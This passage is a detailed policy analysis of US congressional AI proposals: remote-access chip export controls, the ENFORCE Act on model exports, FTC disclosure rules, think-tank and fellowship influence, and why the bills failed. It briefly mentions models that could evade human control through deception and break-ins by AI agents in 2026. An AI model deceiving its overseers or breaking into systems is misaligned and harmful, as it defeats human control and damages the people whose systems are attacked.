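The bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee the day Jackson introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* lists no later action.

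### The Remote Access Security Act

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican who had cosponsored Jackson's bill, introduced H.R. 8152 on 29 April 2024. Instead of ordering one ban, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) would have added "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. In the version that the House passed, use of an item counts as remote access if:

1. The item is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods and technologies subject to export rules, and is under American jurisdiction, wherever it physically is.
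2. A foreign person uses it through a network from somewhere else.
3. That use may pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy.

The bill's main example of such a risk is training an AI model that could make it much easier to create weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also mentions quantum computers and hacking tools. Because the text introduces all of these with "such as", BIS could have acted against other uses.

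The first condition addresses the foreign-cloud problem in H.R. 4683. BIS could have regulated access to an American H100 in Malaysia even if a Malaysian company owned it. Enforcement would still have been difficult because renting a chip abroad involves no shipment for inspectors to find. To learn of a rental, BIS would have needed the provider's records or a tip, though it could have threatened to stop the provider from buying more chips.

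Lawler's bill, H.R. 8152, mainly gave officials the power to make rules, whereas H.R. 4683 ordered Commerce to impose a ban. Under H.R. 8152, the President would first have determined which items warranted controls, and BIS could then have required licenses for some rentals but not others. Lawler therefore overstated the bill's effect when he told the House that once it became law, "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited".

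Those rules would have needed a practical test for risk. A provider can't tell from a rental agreement whether the finished model will help someone make a pathogen, but it can estimate training compute. The bill would have let BIS adopt a compute threshold but did not suggest a number. The agency had asked for comment on the idea of a threshold in October 2023.

The choice of test would have mattered for small models. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 H100s from an American provider and trains a biology model for three days at 40% of full speed, using about 10^23 operations. Executive Order 14110's interim test for foreign cloud customers would not have covered the rental, because it required 10^26 operations and a much larger cluster. H.R. 4683 would have banned the rental outright. Under H.R. 8152, BIS could have required a license because of what the model might do. If the agency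 had instead adopted the order's 10^26 threshold for all rentals, the company could have gone ahead.

The bill also lacks a know-your-customer (KYC) rule like the one for foreign customers in S. 5616, although a provider could hardly comply without identifying its customers. A Chinese company could still have tried renting through an American subsidiary. That would probably have failed if employees in Shanghai logged in themselves, since they would be foreign persons using the chips remotely. It might have worked if the subsidiary's American staff trained the model and sent it to the parent company, which is one reason controls on chips and controls on models overlap.

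The Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8152 by unanimous consent on 16 May 2024, according to the legislative tracker Open States. Meeks said the sponsors then revised the text, with advice from the administration, to set its scope and add offensive cyber operations to the uses that export controls should address.

The House passed the bill on 9 September under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against it, and members voted by voice, so there is no count. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* shows no further action before the bill lapsed.

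Lawler tried again in the next Congress, introducing H.R. 2683 on 7 April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, according to his office's *Congressman Lawler Debates Remote Access Security Act on House Floor*. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill reached the House floor on 12 January 2026 and this time received a recorded vote, which was 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting.

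The Senate again sent the bill to the Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate bill with the same name, S. 3519, in December 2025, and it went to the same committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill as being in that committee in August 2026. Each bill will lapse unless it becomes law before 3 January 2027.

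### The ENFORCE Act and exports of models

While the cloud bills dealt with foreigners using American chips to train models, H.R. 8315, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, concerned models that Americans had already trained or might help foreigners build. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2024 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. SC Media, citing Reuters, reported that it came out of consultation with the Biden administration.

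BIS could restrict the sale of an H100 to a Chinese company, but McCaul's committee argued that an American developer could sell the same company its most powerful model without applying for a license. The bill as introduced, which appears in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), would have let the President, acting through Commerce, do two things:

1. Require a license to export or transfer a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term that includes the model's parameters.
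2. Control what Americans do in connection with such systems, wherever those Americans are. For example, officials could require a leading AI company to carry out security checks before working with a laboratory linked to the Chinese military.

The same powers would have covered other emerging technologies the government had identified as essential to national security. The bill authorized BIS to use these powers but did not require it to.

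A model would have been covered if it performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The examples of dangerous tasks closely match those in H.R. 8152. A model with safeguards would still have been covered, since a user might remove them. Officials could also have covered a model if they reasonably expected it to have dangerous abilities, for instance because such abilities had appeared unexpectedly in similar models.

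The bill's definition did not include training compute or model size, although the similar definition in Executive Order 14110 did include model size. Like the capability-based approach that the Senate roadmap recommended a week later, the bill could therefore cover a small biology model, but developers would have been less certain before testing whether their models were covered.

The definition was also temporary. Commerce would have had to replace it within a year, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and then update it as necessary. The departments were to consider "technical and non-technical factors", which would have allowed a compute threshold. Commerce could then have changed that threshold itself, whereas changing the one in S. 5616 would have required another act of Congress.

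The second power was broader than the committee's examples. Read literally, the bill would have let officials require licenses for Americans' "other activities that may support the design, development, production" or use of a covered system. The clause did not require the activity to involve a foreigner, so it might have covered a company training a model in Texas. A court would probably have read it more narrowly, because the power served the purposes of an export statute. Still, a sentence limiting the power to foreign collaboration would have prevented its use for domestic licensing.

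Enforcing export rules on models would have been harder than enforcing them on chips. A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, while a cluster of 10,000 H100s fills a large part of a building. In Axios's *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, said that controls on closed models, which developers do not publish, would do little to hold back China because officials could not easily track the software. He thought they would also hurt companies like OpenAI and help Meta, which published its models.

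His first point is strongest for copies already outside the developer's control. A license rule would still have stopped a law-abiding company from selling a model to a military contractor.

### The objection about open models

Four civil liberties and technology groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, feared that the bill would let Commerce ban the online publication of models. In a letter to the committee dated 21 May 2024, they argued that publishing a model online counts as exporting it because it becomes available abroad (ACLU, 2024). They warned that a ban would deprive researchers, journalists and civil rights groups of models that they could examine for bias or adapt cheaply for scientific work.

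Export rules already exempt "published" software, but only if the publisher places no restrictions on further distribution. The letter pointed out that developers often release models under licenses that forbid harmful uses or allow only research. A model that most people would call open might therefore fall outside the exemption because of license terms meant to prevent misuse.

The groups also raised First Amendment concerns. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. Legal scholars disagree about whether a model's parameters deserve the same protection, since people don't read them to exchange ideas. But the bill covered whole AI systems, including their code. If a court treated a ban as a restriction on speech, the government would have to present real evidence of harm and show that the ban was closely fitted to that harm.

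The groups doubted that the bill could pass that test. Its list of dangers contained only examples, so officials could have controlled models for other national security reasons. Congress could have solved this by making the list exclusive. The groups also argued that there was no evidence, only speculation, that AI added appreciably to biological, cyber or similar risks. That objection was reasonable in May 2024, but the cyber part is harder to defend after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

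McCaul said the following day that BIS could write controls for closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The introduced text allowed this but did not require it. The licensing clause also covered items "not subject to control" under the existing statute, which might have let officials bypass the exemption for published software.

The bill would also have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which generally keeps the President from using emergency powers to restrict the exchange of information. The act has an exception for material controlled under an export law that Congress has since repealed, and the bill would have replaced that reference with one to the current law. The committee presented the change as an update, but Reuters reported in *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* that it would remove obstacles to regulating exports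 of open-source AI. Reuters also noted that a Beijing research laboratory had said most homegrown Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama.

The ACLU and its allies wanted either the bill's text or a committee report to direct BIS to treat open models as published software. They did not ask the committee to reject the bill. Putting the direction in the text would have been safer for them, since a committee report is not law. But it would also have left the government unable to stop the publication of a dangerous model, and an export rule would be useless after the model's release.

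The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act 43–3 on 22 May, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The full House never voted on the bill. Congress Docket's *ENFORCE Act* lists the committee vote as the last action.

### A computing figure for the Federal Trade Commission

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California introduced H.R. 6881, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), on 22 December 2023, mainly to help copyright owners and consumers. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to set disclosure standards for AI models within nine months. The FTC would have decided what information companies had to submit to it and what they had to publish.

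The bill listed items for the FTC to consider requiring, including sources of training data, test results and "the computational power used to train and operate the foundation model". Because the FTC only had to consider these items, it could have left computing power out of its standards.

"Computational power" was also imprecise, since it could mean the total operations in training, the speed of the machines, or the number of chips. For a model in use, the figure might be per answer or per month. The FTC would have had to choose a measure before anyone could compare companies. Consistent figures would have been useful, since the Congressional Research Service had complained that many developers did not publish their training compute. Companies might reasonably have wanted to give these figures only to the FTC, because competitors could use them to estimate their costs.

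The bill covered anyone providing a foundation model with more than 30,000 monthly users or more than 100,000 monthly outputs. It defined a foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had a wide range of uses, and generally had at least one billion parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

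These figures are far below the thresholds in other proposals. A model with one billion parameters uses about two billion operations per token, so 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each take about 10^17 operations. A single H100 running at a tenth of its full speed could produce the answers in 17 minutes. The proposal could therefore have covered many small companies, provided their models met the risk condition.

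That condition, which resembles the one in Executive Order 14110, fits poorly with the bill's purpose. An image generator trained on photographers' work without permission might pose no serious risk to security or public health, so its owner could argue that the law did not apply, leaving copyright owners with no disclosure about its training data. The developer of a much larger model could also have avoided disclosure by using it only internally, because the bill's thresholds were based on users and outputs, not training compute.

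A company that broke the standards would have faced the penalties for an unfair or deceptive business practice. The bill would have authorized $10 million for the FTC's work in its first year and $3 million a year after that. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* lists no later action.

Beyer introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, in March 2026, and it went to the same committee. According to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, the bill covers models with more than 10 million monthly users, over 300 times the earlier threshold, which removes most of the burden on small firms. The text from Beyer's office, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), keeps the item on computing power.

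### The House task force's report

On 17 December 2024, two days before Romney's group introduced S. 5616, the House's bipartisan AI task force published a 273-page report. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the 24-member task force. It consulted more than 100 experts and, according to Claims Journal (2024), produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

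The task force's report does not appear to recommend a compute threshold, chip tracking or on-chip mechanisms. Its closing pages list export controls among the subjects the task force had not fully explored, as Fox News reported in *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The list also includes supply chains. The limited work on export controls explains much of the apparent lack of chip recommendations, since chip tracking and on-chip mechanisms were mostly proposed as ways to enforce those controls. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a compute threshold, which Congress could apply to domestic developers.

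The task force report's section on data centers was about electricity. UTC's *House releases Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force report* (2024), from a trade group for utilities, describes the section as focused on keeping the grid reliable and power affordable. On national security, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted Congress to watch the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons closely, with the House Armed Services Committee taking the lead. The task force left export controls for the responsible committees and future Congresses to investigate, three months after the House had passed Lawler's bill on remote access.

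## Which provisions drew on think-tank work

Think-tank researchers had published or testified about most of the ideas in these proposals before any member of Congress proposed them in writing. That doesn't show that a congressional office used their work. BIS, the Congressional Research Service and the AI companies were discussing the same ideas, often in the same months, and a staff member could have read about one in a newspaper.

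Evidence for a link can take four forms, listed roughly from strongest to weakest:

- Named: the proposal, or the sponsors' letter presenting it, identifies the source.
- Advised: the source's authors testified to the sponsors or advised them, and recommended something similar.
- Matched: the wording or design closely follows an earlier publication.
- In circulation: people were discussing the idea at the time, but nothing more specific connects it to the proposal.

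These grades describe how well the evidence supports a link to a source, not how much the source mattered. Senators can cite a witness to support a decision they had already made, or copy from a paper without citing it. A nearly word-for-word match can be better evidence of a link than public testimony.

| Provision | Congressional proposal | Government source | Think-tank source |
|---|---|---|---|
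| Compute-triggered licensing | Romney framework | Executive Order 14110, for the threshold only: named | RAND and CSIS witnesses, for approval before release: advised |
| Cluster and data-center reporting | Romney framework; S. 5616 | Executive Order 14110: named in the framework, matched in the bill | RAND witness: advised |
| KYC for chips and cloud | Romney framework; S. 5616 | Executive Order 14110, for cloud firms: named in the sponsors' letter; a 2021 order: matched | RAND and CSIS witnesses, for large computing jobs and cloud firms: advised; CNAS, for chip sellers: in circulation |
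| Control of remote access | H.R. 4683; H.R. 8152 | Biden administration, for the later text of H.R. 8152: advised | CNAS: in circulation |
| On-chip security | Senate roadmap | BIS request of October 2023: in circulation | CNAS and RAND reports: in circulation |

Apart from the license itself, the evidence for a government source is at least as good as the evidence for a think tank.

### From the hearing to S. 5616

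The best-documented think-tank link is between Hassan's September 2023 hearing and S. 5616, a bill she later joined. The bill's fifth finding cites testimony at that hearing that advanced models could contribute to extreme national security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. The finding doesn't identify which of the three witnesses, from RAND, CSIS and CSET, gave that testimony. But the sponsors took the sentence almost word for word from their April 2024 letter, and a footnote in the Senate copy of that letter names Jeff Alstott of RAND.

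According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Alstott told Romney that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that "no part of government" had clear authority over a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. S. 5616 would have created an office with much of that authority. Alstott also twice used the phrase "broadly capable", which appears in both the framework's and the bill's definitions of a frontier model.

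The finding covers the danger and the missing authority, but not chips, clusters or customer checks. The evidence that those provisions drew on think-tank work is the framework's structure. Alstott wanted oversight of hardware, training and release, and the framework has a heading for each. The match is significant because Romney had said at the hearing that he didn't understand what the stages were.

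The individual ideas are harder to credit to Alstott. In his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, Romney mentioned a new agency, expert testing of models before release, and tracking of powerful chips. He had heard these ideas in earlier discussions, and said senators had been getting briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community". Alstott may therefore have contributed more to the framework's organization than to its contents. Alstott, in turn, credited his point about existing agencies to Senator Todd Young, who later helped write the roadmap.

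The sponsors left out or weakened several of Alstott's recommendations. He wanted an independent assessor, but the bill would have had developers run the government's test themselves. Neither the framework nor the bill included his two recommendations about companies that synthesize DNA, although biological weapons were among the senators' main concerns.

The other two witnesses had less visible influence. Gregory Allen had recommended licensing and customer checks by cloud companies, and the framework contains both. But he told the senators that he was speaking for himself and that CSIS takes no policy positions, so these were not CSIS recommendations. Dewey Murdick of CSET had most emphasized harm reporting, better auditing and how slowly any new organization grows. But the bill has no general system for reporting harm, and it would have set up a new office within 180 days.

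The April letter has 28 footnotes, and the only document about compute rules among them is Executive Order 14110. The letter does not cite the CNAS papers, RAND's hardware paper or Shavit's scheme for monitoring training. The senators mostly cited research to show that AI could be dangerous, including a CSET paper on disinformation, though their framework does not cover that subject.

They also cited RAND's October 2023 interim paper on AI and biological attacks, but not the finished study. RAND published that in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams that had used a language model and those of teams that had not. This result doesn't rule out danger from the later models the framework covered, but the letter appeared almost three months afterward and didn't mention it.

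### The route through the executive order

The framework names Executive Order 14110 as the source of its threshold of 10^26 operations, and suggests using the order's level for hardware reports too. S. 5616 doesn't name the order, but its drafters evidently used the order's text. The bill and the order both define a large computing site with the phrases "physically co-located" and "theoretical maximum computing capacity". The bill's definition of red-teaming also repeats most of the order's list of flaws to look for, but shortens "harmful or discriminatory outputs" to "harmful outputs", presumably because the bill dealt only with weapons and cyber risks.

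Any think-tank influence on these provisions could therefore have come through the White House. The order's use of the Defense Production Act to collect reports closely matches what RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recommended six months earlier, and there is evidence that RAND helped draft the order.

Most of that evidence comes from a December 2023 Politico report. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on it in a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had reported that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the compute provisions. Alstott's title at the hearing was senior information scientist. Cruz added that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help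 a few days before President Biden signed the order.

RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz, a spokesperson told reporters that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND exists to conduct and share research. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out work by his staff. RAND does not seem to have denied contributing, and the dispute is about how much it contributed and who did the work.

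Cruz's letter is hostile to the order, which he describes as part of a campaign to censor Americans, and he exaggerates when he claims that it "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order did include DNA screening and reports on large clusters, but its customer checks applied only to foreigners, while Alstott wanted them for anyone running a very large computation. Most importantly, its compute provisions left out the independent assessments he recommended and the power to hold back unsafe models.

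It is also unclear who chose 10^26. Matheny's example in April was probably somewhat lower, and Alstott had given no number for training runs, saying only "several times larger" than any existing system.

Alstott testified to Hassan and Romney on 19 September 2023, and the President signed the order on 30 October. If Alstott helped draft the order, the senators may have heard RAND's ideas from him at the hearing and then met them again in the order, with the authority of the White House. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the White House before joining RAND, so it is hard to separate think-tank ideas from government ones.

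Customer checks for cloud companies go back to January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing. The concern then was foreign hackers using American servers. S. 5616 defines these services in nearly the same words as the 2021 order. AI researchers may have helped persuade the senators to include cloud companies, but the legal language already existed.

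Neither order placed the same duty on chip sellers. CNAS had suggested in October 2023 that exporters screen more carefully, and the Center for AI Policy wanted a record of every transfer. But BIS had long published "know your customer" guidance for exporters, so the drafters could have extended the idea to AI chips without a think tank's suggestion.

### Remote access and on-chip security

H.R. 4683, the first bill on renting chips to China, cited reports that Chinese entities were already renting them. CNAS had written about this in 2023, but so had journalists, and nothing in the bill indicates that it drew on CNAS's work in particular.

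The evidence for H.R. 8152 is better and suggests that the bill drew on the executive branch. Gregory Meeks told the House that the sponsors had revised it with the administration's advice. The bill's examples of dangerous models also closely resemble those in Executive Order 14110, and they include evading human control through deception, which is unusual in a bill. MIRI asked the Romney group to cover loss of control in May 2024, but S. 5616 instead barred officials from requiring tests for it. The House export bills still included loss of control, most likely because of the order or the officials who advised on the bills.

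Some policy groups responded to existing bills. In June 2024, more than a month after Michael McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act, the Future of Life Institute urged Congress to pass it with clarifications, so that developers could not get around it by publishing their models. The ACLU had asked for nearly the opposite, protection for published models.

The roadmap's sentence on "on-chip security mechanisms" appeared four months after the CNAS and RAND reports on chips, so someone in one of the four senators' offices could have read them by then. The roadmap's wording is closer to the CNAS report, whose subtitle includes "on-chip mechanisms", than to the RAND paper, which uses "hardware-enabled". But engineers commonly use "on-chip", so the similarity is weak evidence that the sentence drew on the CNAS report.

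The sentence has other plausible sources. It appears in a paragraph about BIS, which had asked the public for ideas on hardware controls in October 2023. Hassan had called for restrictions in AI hardware a month earlier, and Matheny had proposed embedded controls in April. The working group held its forum on national security in December, before either report came out. An email or a staff member's account could establish where the sentence came from, but without one it is only clear that the idea was already being discussed.

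### The dispute over funded fellows

A think tank can influence a bill without publishing anything if people who share its views work in the sponsor's office. Politico raised this concern in an October 2023 report about Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the findings. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

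A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for the fellows' positions. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would push Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, in 2017.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of an Open Philanthropy program, places fellows of this kind. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon took no policy positions and let each fellow and host office set the fellow's agenda. He said it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He also said some fellows who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of them, and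 argued that government needed its own technical experts so that it would not have to rely on the companies.

Zwetsloot's reply addresses whether anyone gave the fellows instructions, but does less to answer a concern about selection. Horizon chose the fellows, trained them part-time for about ten weeks and paid most of them a base salary of $105,000 a year. An office offered free expert help will probably accept it, and the expert brings a view of which risks matter. Fellows could also spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress, bringing ideas that would not be cited in any footnote.

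Open Philanthropy also funded RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million, which Matheny used for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, also for him to spend as he saw fit. The second gift came too late to explain work on an order signed that month. Cruz pointed out that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board. Matheny had been one of five members of a trust that Anthropic created to help oversee the company.

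None of this shows that a fellow or a donor wrote a provision, and the proposals don't fit the accusation very well. The senators who wrote the roadmap had three of the fellows in their offices, but they preferred a test of capabilities to a compute threshold and did not propose licensing. Blumenthal's framework did call for licensing, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for that in May, so a fellow's influence isn't needed to explain it. The framework also omitted the compute threshold that Altman had called the easiest test. Romney's group relied most on a compute threshold, but Lazzaro's list of offices with fellows includes none of the group's members.

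The grantmaker's beneficiaries also disagreed with one another. Zwetsloot, who had helped start CSET, said Open Philanthropy was its main funder too. Yet at the September hearing, CSET's director doubted that Hassan's hardware controls could work and thought AI added little to biological danger, while RAND's witness asked for assessments before, during and after training. And support for chip controls was wider than this network. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that national security hawks also favored export controls, because of China. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good, and many people in it worry about catastrophic AI risks.)

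Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Lazzaro puts federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2022 at nearly $69 million, about 26 times as much. But the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI, and a fellow who drafts memos inside a senator's office may have more influence per dollar than a visiting lobbyist.

A better-founded concern is that the funding makes agreement look stronger than it is. A senator might hear the same idea from a RAND witness, a White House official who had read RAND's drafts and a fellow working in the next room, and count it as three independent opinions. Tracing a provision presents the same problem, because several similar sources may go back to one person.

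### The mechanisms Congress left out

No congressional proposal from 2023 or 2024 covered here would have required a registry of individual chips, location verification or limits on use built into the hardware. Such requirements would have been easier to trace to think-tank work than a duty to report. For example, a bill that set up random chip inspections by mail would almost certainly have drawn on work from CNAS.

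The Romney framework came closest to a registry by requiring large purchases to be reported, but this would not have identified individual chips or their later owners. S. 5616 dropped that requirement and relied on what foreign customers told the seller for location information.

The proposals restricted use only through legal rules for people, as in the two House bills on remote access. None of the four House bills required a hardware feature, nor did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and the roadmap raised only the question of whether on-chip security was feasible.

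Congress had not necessarily considered and rejected the think tanks' designs. CNAS addressed its plans mainly to the executive branch and asked Congress for little besides funding.

Location verification appeared in a bill in the next Congress, the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's August 2025 draft listed "ping-based" checks, the method IAPS described in May 2024. No bill in the 118th Congress matched the design in a think-tank hardware report nearly as closely.

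## Why none of the proposals became law

Some of the proposals never became bills, and one passed the House. The last two rows of this table are included for comparison and show Senate AI bills whose original texts had no compute threshold.

| Proposal | Furthest point reached | Date | Time left before 3 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Framework only | 8 September 2023 | Nearly 16 months |
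| Romney group's framework | Framework only, until it became S. 5616 | 16 April 2024 | 8½ months |
| Senate AI Working Group's roadmap | Recommendations to committees | 15 May 2024 | 7½ months |
| H.R. 4683, on renting chips to China | Introduced | 17 July 2023 | 17½ months |
| H.R. 6881, on disclosure | Introduced | 22 December 2023 | 12 months |
| S. 5616, on frontier models | Introduced | 19 December 2024 | 15 days |
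| H.R. 8315, on model exports | Approved by a House committee | 22 May 2024 | 7 months |
| H.R. 8152, on remote access | Passed the House | 9 September 2024 | Nearly 4 months |
| S. 3312, on high-impact uses of AI | Reported by a Senate committee | 18 December 2024 | 16 days |
| S. 4178, on an AI safety institute | Reported by a Senate committee | 18 December 2024 | 16 days |

Most bills fail. Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 15,000 bills and enacted fewer than 300 laws, or about 2%, though the rate is somewhat higher counting bills that passed as part of larger ones. Only five of the eight compute and chip proposals were bills, and at a 2% rate, the expected number of enactments among five bills is about 0.1.

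The two bills that won a committee's approval dealt with exports and foreign access, and both came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. No proposal to regulate developers, chip sellers or data centers inside the United States reached a committee vote.

### Two bills without a compute threshold

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, in November 2023. The original text sorts AI systems by the decisions they make. A "high-impact" system is one built to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system makes decisions about critical infrastructure, criminal justice or the collection of biometric data without consent. A system falls into either category only if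 it also poses a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

High-impact systems would have needed transparency reports, and critical-impact systems would have needed risk assessments and certification. Coverage depended on how a system was used, so a small model that screened job applicants could have been covered, while a model trained with 10^27 operations could have been exempt if nobody used it for such decisions. IBM's Christina Montgomery had asked for a similar approach, regulating uses, in May 2023.

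S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, would have required even less of companies. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in April 2024. It would have established the AI Safety Institute at NIST in law to develop voluntary standards and to evaluate AI systems using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. The original text defines a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale" but doesn't quantify that scale.

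The Commerce Committee approved both bills on 31 July 2024 and replaced their texts with substitutes. That day Sen. John Thune's office still described his bill as aimed at the "highest-impact applications of AI" (*Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024), which suggests that the committee hadn't switched it to a compute-based test. The committee took another 140 days to report the bills formally. It reported S. 3312 on 18 December without a written report, according to Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023*, and S. 4178 the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Both went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for a floor vote, but neither got a vote.

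S. 4178 is the more useful comparison because it had no compute threshold and also failed. It imposed almost no duties, and its sponsor chaired the committee that considered it. Its cosponsors included Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Chuck Schumer, three of the four senators behind the roadmap, and as majority leader Schumer largely decided what the Senate voted on. The bill still didn't get a floor vote, so the compute threshold in S. 5616 can't be the whole reason that S. 5616 failed, though it may have hurt its chances.

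The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A year later, Congress still had not formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### How much the calendar explains

Timing almost fully explains why S. 5616 did not become law. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists one action on the bill, its introduction. That came fifteen days before the end of that Congress, with Christmas in between, which left no realistic time for a hearing, a committee vote and passage by both chambers. It was also too late to attach the bill to that year's defense bill, the usual shortcut, because the Senate had passed the final version the day before S. 5616 was introduced.

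Romney had announced in September 2023 that he would not run again, so he could not reintroduce the bill, but his four cosponsors were staying in the Senate. They may have mainly wanted to leave a finished text for the next Congress, which is how Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill, but that is a guess about their motives. The congressional calendar also doesn't explain why it took eight months to turn a two-page framework into a bill.

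The election year and a divided Congress, with Republicans holding the House and Democrats the Senate, probably slowed everything in the table. In May 2024, SecurityWeek reported that these conditions would make AI legislation difficult to pass. But the House passed H.R. 8152 eight weeks before the election with no recorded votes against it, so an uncontroversial bill could still get through one chamber.

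Lack of time explains very little about why the earlier bills did not become law. H.R. 4683 had almost a year and a half to get a hearing, and H.R. 6881 had a year.

### Proposals that nobody could vote on

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the roadmap could not become law because neither was a bill. This does not explain why the senators had no bill.

*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that when critics complained about the lack of legislative proposals, Schumer replied that he had never meant the roadmap to produce legislation. He said it was supposed to inform the committees, which he hoped would come out with bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year.

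The working group published its roadmap five months after its last forum, which left committees seven and a half months before the Congress ended, several of them taken up by the election campaign. The Commerce Committee acted within 11 weeks, but on bills that senators had introduced before the roadmap. No committee turned the roadmap's sentence about on-chip security into a bill. If Schumer's group had written bill text in the autumn of 2023, committees would have had a year to work on it, but its four senators couldn't agree on a compute threshold and might not have agreed on a text either.

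Blumenthal and Hawley have not publicly explained why they missed their target of a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. One likely reason is that a bill would have had to settle the hardest questions, including which models needed a license and at what stage.

### Which committee owned the problem

Jurisdiction over AI was split among several committees. The Blumenthal–Hawley plan came from a Judiciary subcommittee, but when the two senators finally introduced a bill in 2025, it went to the Commerce Committee. Romney and Hassan held their hearing in a Homeland Security subcommittee, but their bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department and used BIS's export categories, which fall under the Banking Committee. Frazier observed that committees often lack the flexibility to handle subjects that cross their boundaries.

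The Senate normally sends a bill to the single committee whose subject dominates it, while the House can send a bill to several committees, each of which can hold it up. A narrow bill therefore has an advantage in the House. H.R. 8152 would have amended one export statute and needed approval from only the Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it 17 days after Mike Lawler introduced it.

Lawler's first bill stalled in the Senate Banking Committee, and so did his second version, which the House passed in January 2026. The obstacle was a single committee with full control of the subject, not divided jurisdiction, since the first bill needed only one committee in the Senate, as it had in the House. The Banking Committee did not have to give a reason for not acting.

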